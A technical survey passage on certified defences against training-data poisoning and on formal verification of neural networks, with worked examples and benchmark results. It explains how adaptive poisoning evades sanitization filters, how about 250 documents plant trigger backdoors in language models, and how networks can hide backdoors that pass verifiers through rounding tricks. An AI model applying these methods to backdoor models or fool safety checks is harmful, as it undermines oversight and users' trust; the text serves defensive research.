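The experiments used both filters together. The source of the centres matters a great deal. An oracle filter uses the true centres, which no real defender knows. Steinhardt and colleagues analysed it because a dataset that is vulnerable even with an oracle filter is a cause for worry. A fitted filter estimates the centres from the training data, including the poisoned points.

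### From the worst attack to a formula

The defender wants to know the highest test loss that any poisoned set can cause. Computing this directly is hopeless, since it would mean retraining the model for every possible set. Steinhardt and colleagues replaced it with an easier quantity in three steps:

- They replaced the loss on new inputs with the average loss on the clean training points. The two are close if the dataset is large and the defender uses regularisation, which keeps the weights small and so limits overfitting.
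- They added the loss on the poisoned points that get through the filter. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total, and the result is still an upper bound.
- They assumed that the filter removes no clean points. This does little harm as long as the filter spares the points that matter for training.

After these steps, the attacker is trying to raise exactly the quantity that the defender's training procedure lowers. Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on one point, C for the clean points, P for the poisoned ones and F for the set of points that the filter admits. The worst case is then

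$$M = \max_{P \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in C} \ell(\theta;x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in P} \ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

Here the attacker commits to the poison and the defender answers with the best model for the mixture. Now suppose that the order were reversed, so that the attacker could see the model before choosing the poison. The attacker would do at least as well, so the reversed game gives an upper bound on M. It is also much easier to solve. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best move is to find the one admitted point with the highest loss and add qn copies of it. This gives

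$$M \le \min_\theta U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell(\theta;x,y) \;+\; q\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

or the average clean loss plus q times the largest loss of any point that the filter admits. A search over every possible dataset has become a search for a single point. U(θ) is at least M for every θ, so a defender who stops minimising early still has a valid bound, only a looser one.

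The algorithm starts from θ = 0 and repeats these steps qn times:

1. Find the admitted point with the highest loss under the current model, and save it.
2. Compute U(θ), and keep the value if it is the lowest so far.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the clean loss plus q times the loss on the point just found.

The lowest value of U is the upper bound on M. The saved points form a poisoned dataset of the permitted size, and training on it together with the clean data gives a lower bound on M. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge as the dataset grows if the loss is convex in θ, which means it has no separate local minima. The gap between the bounds is at most the average regret, which is how much worse the algorithm's models did per step than the best single model chosen in hindsight.

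### A small example

In an example with one input feature x, θ is a single number and the model predicts the sign of θx. Half the clean points are at +2 with label +1, and half are at −2 with label −1. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθx), which is zero only if the model is right by a margin of at least 1. The attacker has q = 0.3.

Suppose the filter admits points within 1 of their class centre. Positive points must then lie between 1 and 3, and negative points between −3 and −1. At θ = 1, the clean points have a margin of 2, and the worst admissible point, a positive point at 1, has a margin of 1. Both terms of U are zero, so the bound is 0 and the attacker cannot achieve anything.

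A filter of width 3 admits a positive point at −1, which is on the wrong side of zero. Its loss is 1 + θ for any positive θ, so

$$U(\theta) = \max(0,\,1-2\theta) + 0.3\,(1+\theta).$$

The first term falls faster than the second rises until θ = 0.5, after which the first term is zero and the second keeps rising. The minimum is therefore at θ = 0.5, where U = 0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. An attacker who puts all the poison at −1 with a positive label makes training return θ = 0.5 with a total loss of 0.45, so M is exactly 0.45.

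The attack has nevertheless failed. At θ = 0.5 the model still classifies every clean point correctly with zero loss. The whole 0.45 is loss on the attacker's points, which the derivation added to the total. The bound is much tighter when an attack succeeds. With a very loose filter of width 9, the best bound is 1.3, at θ = 0. The attacker can now put all the poison at −7 with a positive label, which moves θ to −1/7. The model then fits the poison perfectly, gets every clean point wrong and has an average clean loss of about 1.29.

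### Results with oracle and fitted filters

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate. The two image datasets were MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. MNIST-1-7 contains the 13,007 MNIST training images of the digits 1 and 7. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained neural network.

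With an oracle filter and 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. The strongest attack reached 4%. The algorithm's own attack consistently outperformed two standard attacks, one that flipped the labels of clean points and one that moved the poison by gradient steps.

The same defence failed on text. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, which the classifier sorts into favourable and unfavourable by the words they contain. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, and most have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another way to alter a point without the filter removing it, while the two class centres stay close together. On both IMDB and Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, a wide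 gap remained between the bound and the best attack, partly because the bound allows fractional word counts, which no real document can have.

Filters fitted to the poisoned data did much worse than oracle filters. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker places most of the poison at one carefully chosen spot, which pulls the estimated class centre towards it. This tilts the line between the two class centres, and the slab filter, which measures along that line, then admits points far on the wrong side. At 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets.

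The certificate for a fitted filter is weaker evidence than the one for an oracle. Computing it requires finding the worst way to divide the poison among up to four locations, and Steinhardt and colleagues searched for this by trying random divisions. A random search can miss the true maximum, so the upper bound is partly empirical. But a division has only three free numbers, so a search with enough samples is unlikely to miss by much.

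They also conceded three limits. First, the bound is invalid if the loss is not convex, as with neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Second, the method needs the clean data, which a defender under attack cannot separate from the poison, so they recommend it for judging a defence at the design stage and not as a guarantee for a deployed system. Third, the bound is approximate. It replaces test loss with training loss, which statistical theory supports. It also assumes that the filter does no harm to the clean data, which is less well supported because the thresholds in their illustrations discard 30% of the clean points.

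### Attacks on five practical filters

A year later the same three researchers took the attacker's side. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers behind five fitted filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class:

- The distance filter removes points far from their class centre, like the sphere filter.
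- The slab filter is the one from the 2017 work.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that this model fits badly.
- The SVD filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

These filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but none of those attacks was adaptive. Their own adaptive attacks, with 3% poison, raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. Since an attacker may not know which filter the defender will use, a single poisoned dataset had to get past all five. The figures are for the filter that kept the error lowest.

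One technique was to use many copies of the same few poisoned points. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a support vector machine behind a fixed filter of a suitable shape, any model an attacker can produce with many different points can also be produced with copies of just two, one from each class. Copies are each other's nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them. They can also evade the loss filter, because fitting a hundred identical points reduces a model's total training loss more than fitting one.

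The other trick was to start by picking decoy parameters, a model that makes many mistakes on test data but fits the training data fairly well. The attacker then solves for poisoned points that would lead the defender to learn that model. On Enron, this attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, whereas a gradient attack took 286 minutes. The attacker can also use the decoy to predict roughly which points the loss filter will remove. Without a decoy, an improved version of the 2017 attack reached at most 10% error against that filter.

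None of this contradicts the certificates. The 2017 method had certified MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish but could not certify Enron or IMDB, and it had already produced a damaging attack on IMDB. Koh and colleagues' new attacks were less effective on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. To refute a certificate, an attack on one of those two datasets would have to satisfy the certificate's assumptions and still push the loss above the bound.

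The analysis revealed a weakness that testing alone could have missed. In a side experiment on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, Koh and colleagues' gradient attack raised the error by only 1.1 percentage points, or 7.5 when it kept updating its estimate of the filter. A designer who had run only the gradient attack would have thought the defence fairly strong, but the attack derived from the 2017 analysis had raised the error by 39 points.

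The 2017 bound needs regularisation to keep test loss close to training loss. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more damaging against the distance filter, because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data. They also doubt that better outlier detectors will solve the problem, because for many natural distributions, including the multivariate Gaussian, an attacker can badly skew the averages using points that each look normal.

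### Certificates for any learner

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify neural networks without analysing how they learn. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the training set into k parts. A fixed formula assigns each point to a part using only the point's own contents, so adding one point cannot move any other.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same data always give the same model.
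3. For a new input, let the k models vote, and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training point changes one part, and so at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If answer c wins with v_c votes, the result is therefore certain to stay the same for up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{v_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(v_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

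additions and removals. The term 𝟙[c′ < c] equals 1 when c′ comes before c in the list of answers, because ties go to the earlier answer. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other answers. After eight changes "cat" still leads by at least 22 to 20. A ninth could produce a tie. Altering an existing training point counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

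The proof assumes that an attacker fully controls a model once its part of the training data contains one poisoned point. It therefore doesn't require convexity or any assumption about the data distribution. The guarantee also holds if the defender's data already contain poison: if the clean version differs by at most ρ additions and removals, training on it would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that it would not change.

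The certificate also applies to one input at a time, whereas the 2017 bound limits average loss. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such certificates extend to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

 

Other defences have since used voting. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* lists several related to Deep Partition Aggregation, including bagging, which trains the models on random samples of the data and gives bounds that hold with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by letting each training point contribute to several models in a planned way.

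The price of voting is accuracy, because each model sees only a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results, where the last column gives the number of additions and removals that the method can withstand on at least half of the test images:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
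| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes, so large certificates require many parts. But on CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 leaves each model with about 200 images, and the models become so inaccurate that the certificates shrink. A certificate of nine changes covers only 0.018% of the 50,000 training images, and the defender gives up a great deal of accuracy to get it.

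### The lethal dose conjecture

These numbers might be low because the proof is crude, or because no defence could do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue for the second explanation in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to label a given input correctly, then no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than N/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

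The reasoning is that if one example in every m is poisoned, a random sample of m examples will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs m examples to learn the task can therefore hardly avoid training on poison. If CIFAR-10 takes 1,000 images to learn passably, the best possible defence for a training set of 50,000 would tolerate some constant multiple of 50 poisoned images. Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 parts of 1,000 images tolerates at most 25, so it would already be within a constant factor of that limit.

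Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three simplified settings. In one, the learner only has to match groups of inputs to their labels. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, and the learner must memorise each label separately. In the third, each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. The proofs exclude learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always gives the same answer. The conjecture remains unproven for realistic image classification.

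It does suggest that certificates can be improved in practice by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained the voting models on automatically varied copies of their images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned images the vote could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs.

### A fixed number of documents

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which makes large models look hard to attack.

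Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

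The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Further training on clean text weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

The attack failed with 100 documents, though that few might succeed if they were better written. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the tokens survived this training and were more effective in larger models.

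A bound based on the fraction of poisoned data can be true without ruling out this attack. In the 2017 formula, the poison contributes q times the largest loss of an admitted point, which is tiny at q = 0.0000016 unless that loss is enormous. The formula does not apply to neural networks, but even if it did, it would limit only the average loss on ordinary inputs. The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so a model can produce gibberish every time it appears and still have a very low average loss.

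The poisoned fraction of the training data remains informative about general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same design. The loss of quality on clean text approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share. They also prove that if the training objective depended smoothly on the poisoned share, the damage would normally grow with the square of that share. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so a realistic theory of the damage has to include a dependence that is not smooth.

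A defender against backdoors needs a certificate that covers the triggered input itself and limits the attack by number of documents. Partition voting provides one, but the models must be much smaller. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning word needs a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The defender would replace one 13-billion-parameter model with about 500 models, each about 500 times smaller.

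If each part stays the same size, the number of poisoned documents that voting can tolerate should still grow with the training set. Under the lethal dose conjecture, the best defence can also tolerate more poison as N increases. Souly and colleagues' result therefore applies to ordinary training, which gains almost no protection from additional clean data, and does not show that 250 documents can beat every possible defence.

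### Newer certificates

Recent work tries to certify training procedures that people use in practice. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides a single framework for certifying models against poisoning, showing the effect of deleting training data, and differential privacy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further and gives sound and complete certificates for unmodified training, meaning that it certifies a model if and only if no attacker could break it.

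*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to change one prediction, such as a loan applicant who poisons a bank's data to get a loan approved. Finding the exact amount of poison this takes is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on the amount.

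Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend partition voting to text. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token influences later ones, so a certificate for a single vote does not cover a whole sentence. An answer can also have many harmless phrasings. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where the attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output.

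Validity is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for the leader, 30 for the runner-up and 10 for a harmful token. An attacker can bring the runner-up level with the leader by changing 15 votes, but needs to change 25 to do the same for the harmful token. Ghitu and Wicker developed an algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, that calculates the number of changes needed for a harmful token. They used it to certify an AI agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset.

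In tests with practical backdoor attacks, voting also reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is speed, since many models have to process every request. Fine-tuning only part of each model shortens the delay considerably but weakens the guarantee.

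## Proving that a neural network's answer cannot change

A proof that altered inputs cannot change a network's answer has to examine the network itself, unlike partition voting, which protects against altered training data without examining the models that vote. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. It multiplies its inputs by known numbers, adds up the results, applies a few simple functions and repeats. A verifier is a program that takes a network, one input and a perturbation radius r, and tries to prove that every input within r of that input gets the same answer. A successful proof is called a certificate for that input.

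### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad m=0.35-h_1-h_2.$$

The output m is the margin, the score of the correct category minus the score of its rival, so the answer is right when m is positive. The function max(0, z) is a ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. At the input (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units are zero and the margin is 0.35. The attacker may change each input by up to r = 0.1.

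Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network:

1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. So x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₁ + x₂ − 1.
3. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin therefore lies between 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05 and 0.35.

The lower limit is negative, so the proof fails even though no attack exists. The first hidden unit reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4) and the second only at (0.6, 0.6), so no single input can bring both to 0.2. The intervals lose this information because they are calculated separately for each hidden unit.

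Splitting the problem by the signs of the two expressions inside the ReLUs recovers it. Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, and its worst value is easy to find:

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₁ + h₂ | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | 0.35 |
| positive | negative | x₁ − x₂, at most 0.2 | 0.15 |
| negative | positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1, at most 0.2 | 0.15 |
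| positive | positive | 2x₁ − 1, at most 0.2 | 0.15 |

These cases cover every allowed input, so the true worst margin is 0.15 and the input is safe. Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack is enough to determine whether an input is safe. Here, the interval bound was correct but too loose to prove safety.

### Bounds, solvers and branching

Splitting into cases by the sign of each hidden unit's input gives the exact answer, but each extra unit can double the number of cases. With 300 hidden units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers try to avoid most of the splitting.

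CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, does this by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so each hidden unit is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Substituting the two expressions for z gives

$$m\;\ge\;0.35-\big[0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.1\big]-\big[0.5(x_1+x_2-1)+0.1\big]\;=\;0.65-x_1\;\ge\;0.05.$$

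The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound of 0.05 is below the true value of 0.15, but it is positive, so CROWN proves the input safe without splitting.

Interval propagation and CROWN are incomplete, so they may fail to prove a true statement. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or an adversarial example. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early complete verifier, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs are not enough. If every case ends in a contradiction, no allowed input can lead to a forbidden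 output.

Mixed-integer programming gives each uncertain ReLU a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and adds four linear conditions:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

When a = 0, the third condition forces h to be 0, and when a = 1, the fourth forces h to equal z. Decades of work have gone into general-purpose solvers for problems of this form. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest successful attack, and it handled a network with more than 100,000 units.

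Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which alternates between computing quick bounds and splitting the problem into cases. Suppose the constant in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.35. The true worst margin would be 0.05, which is still safe, but CROWN's bound would be −0.05. Branch and bound first splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. In the negative half, h₁ is zero and the straight-line bound on h₂ gives a margin of at least 0.05, which proves that half safe. In the positive half, the bound is still −0.05, but a second split, on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1, completes the proof with three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can prove a branch safe even when it contains billions of cases.

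### Aircraft collision avoidance

Complete verification had its first substantial success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for possible turning instructions, and the system picks the instruction with the lowest score. *Reluplex* proved properties of these networks, which were ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could analyse.

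One ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This covers a whole region of flight, and an engineer can explain why it should hold. Goodfellow and Papernot had objected that verifiers checked arbitrary small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. ACAS Xu avoids this objection because it has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, whereas nobody can describe "all photographs of a cat" as a set of conditions on pixels.

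The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

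### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Verifiers work much better on networks trained with verification in mind. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang showed this in 2018 in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, as did Wong and Kolter in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Both groups computed an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trained the network to lower it, whereas adversarial training reduces only a lower bound.

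On MNIST at r = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues certified that no attack could raise the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter lowered this bound to 5.8%, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma lowered it to 1.47% in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Oddly, training with the crude interval bound usually works better than training with tighter ones. One explanation is that tighter bounds change abruptly as the parameters change, which makes them hard to optimise. But the interval bound alone costs a great deal of accuracy, because it penalises the network for attacks that cannot happen. Recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of training:

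$$L_{\text{train}}=(1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}}+w\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

This mixture is no longer an upper bound, so a verifier has to check the finished network separately. A small weight w can be enough. When Melis and colleagues lowered w, accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose, until w was so low that the proofs began to fail.

In this version, an adversarially trained "teacher" network guides a "student" of the same design, and the interval term keeps the student verifiable. This allows a direct comparison on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network answers correctly and a verifier proves that no change within r can alter the answer.

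| Network | r | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At the usual radius of 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 percentage points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is about five points lower. But its true robust accuracy is known to within one point, because attacks show that it is at most 36.69% and proofs show that it is at least 35.84%. A stronger attack might still bring the teacher's 41.99% down much further. The "about 0%" is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Ten failures would be plausible even if proofs were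 possible for a quarter of the images.

The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for a network called SortNet. Its design guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest pixel change. If the correct category leads by more than 2r, no change within radius r can alter the answer, so no search is needed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the unquestioned leaders at this radius. The most robust adversarially trained model in the *Auto-ART* sample, from 2023, kept 70.69% accuracy under attack at the same radius. The 30-point gap does not measure how much robustness is lost to certification, because the networks differ in many ways and a stronger attack could still lower the 70.69% figure.

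Certified accuracy can understate a network's true robust accuracy, because the verifier may run out of time on some images. Ladner and colleagues describe a network with 66.04% certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255, slightly better than the student's. The verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 6.58% of images, so the true figure could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, 14.33% of images remained undecided.

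### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same problems with comparable hardware. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

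The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors, tunes the slopes of CROWN's straight lines, and switches to mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

| Networks | Parameters | What the attacker can change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
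|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators, some with transformer layers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 inputs | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | from 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | every pixel | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers with certified training | not stated | every pixel | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | every pixel, by 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

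The difficulty of a proof evidently depends less on the number of parameters than on how many hidden units the attacker can switch on or off. A one-pixel change leaves most of VGG-16's units in the same state, whereas a change to every pixel can affect units throughout a much smaller network. These shares do not describe ordinary images, because the organisers of several sets removed the easy cases.

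Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply variable quantities and use functions more complicated than the ReLU. The transformers in the vision set have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The 13-billion-parameter language model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments is about 170,000 times larger.

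Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. This result needs confirmation because the designers had removed every image for which they could find an attack, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that another verifier, Marabou, reported 100% success on transformers in the 2023 competition, but that its proofs turned out to be wrong.

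The competition covers language only indirectly. In one set, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a tiny network classifies the lists. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The best tools proved 418 of these boxes safe and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model or rewordings outside the box.

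### Rounding errors

A proof usually treats the network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Reordering the terms as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 changes the result to 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to construct attacks. They searched for images so close to the limit of what a complete verifier would accept that rounding could decide the result, and found adversarial examples that the verifier had ruled out. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier produced a false proof.

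*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding errors can make a certified radius wrong. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the distance from the input to the boundary between categories, and certificates based on random noise give the same radius. If the computer rounds this distance up by even a tiny amount, an attacker can search near the boundary for a point that lies inside the stated radius but gets the other answer. The attacks also worked on a neural network, using the more conservative radius computed by a verifier. Some attacks succeeded only because ordinary software also rounded the size of the attacker's change, but others succeeded even when that size was measured exactly. The remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the true value.

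An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden backdoor that exploited numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. The networks passed verification even though the backdoor could completely change their behaviour. Verifiers that relied only on bound propagation were not vulnerable to this attack.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a problem that also affects those verifiers. They gave an MNIST classifier small detectors that respond to the precision or order in which a computer adds numbers. One resulting network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, worked when it received images in groups of ten but failed when it received them one at a time.

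Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on these networks, and all ten missed the precision backdoor. The proofs could be correct for the exact formula but false for the program as run. All ten also missed the hardest of the order-based backdoors, although none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered it. For an honestly trained network, the order of addition normally matters only when the margin is close to zero. The danger is greatest for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to check it.

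To solve this problem, the deployed system would have to add numbers in a fixed order, and the verifier would have to follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Better rounding inside the verifier does not solve it. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

### Bugs in the verifiers

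Verifiers are large programs, and a programming mistake can produce a false proof even without an attacker. Developers usually look for mistakes by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, running the network on the counterexample shows whether it is real. If nobody finds a counterexample, this comparison cannot distinguish a false proof from a correct one that was difficult to find.

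Zhou and colleagues created problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to be robust almost everywhere but to fail at particular points, and kept only the failures that strong attacks could not find. The attacks included AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, each for an input that empirical testing would have wrongly classed as robust. In two of the networks, the average counterexample was less than 0.001 from a point with the correct answer.

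Three well-known verifiers reported proofs for some of these inputs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, made the same mistake on networks that average neighbouring pixels, because both used a software library that assumed the averaging windows never overlap or leave gaps. Comparing their results would therefore have shown agreement. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported proofs for 90% to 100% of the hidden counterexamples in the transformers. Its developers suspected a fault in how it interacted with an outside solver but did not find the exact cause.

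The competition now includes problems with known answers, such as a set of logic puzzles encoded as networks, half of them solvable and half not. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 questions correctly and one incorrectly, while NeuralSAT answered eight incorrectly. Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the main track. This is encouraging for a program largely written by an AI agent, but, as Dijkstra warned, testing cannot show that a program has no bugs.

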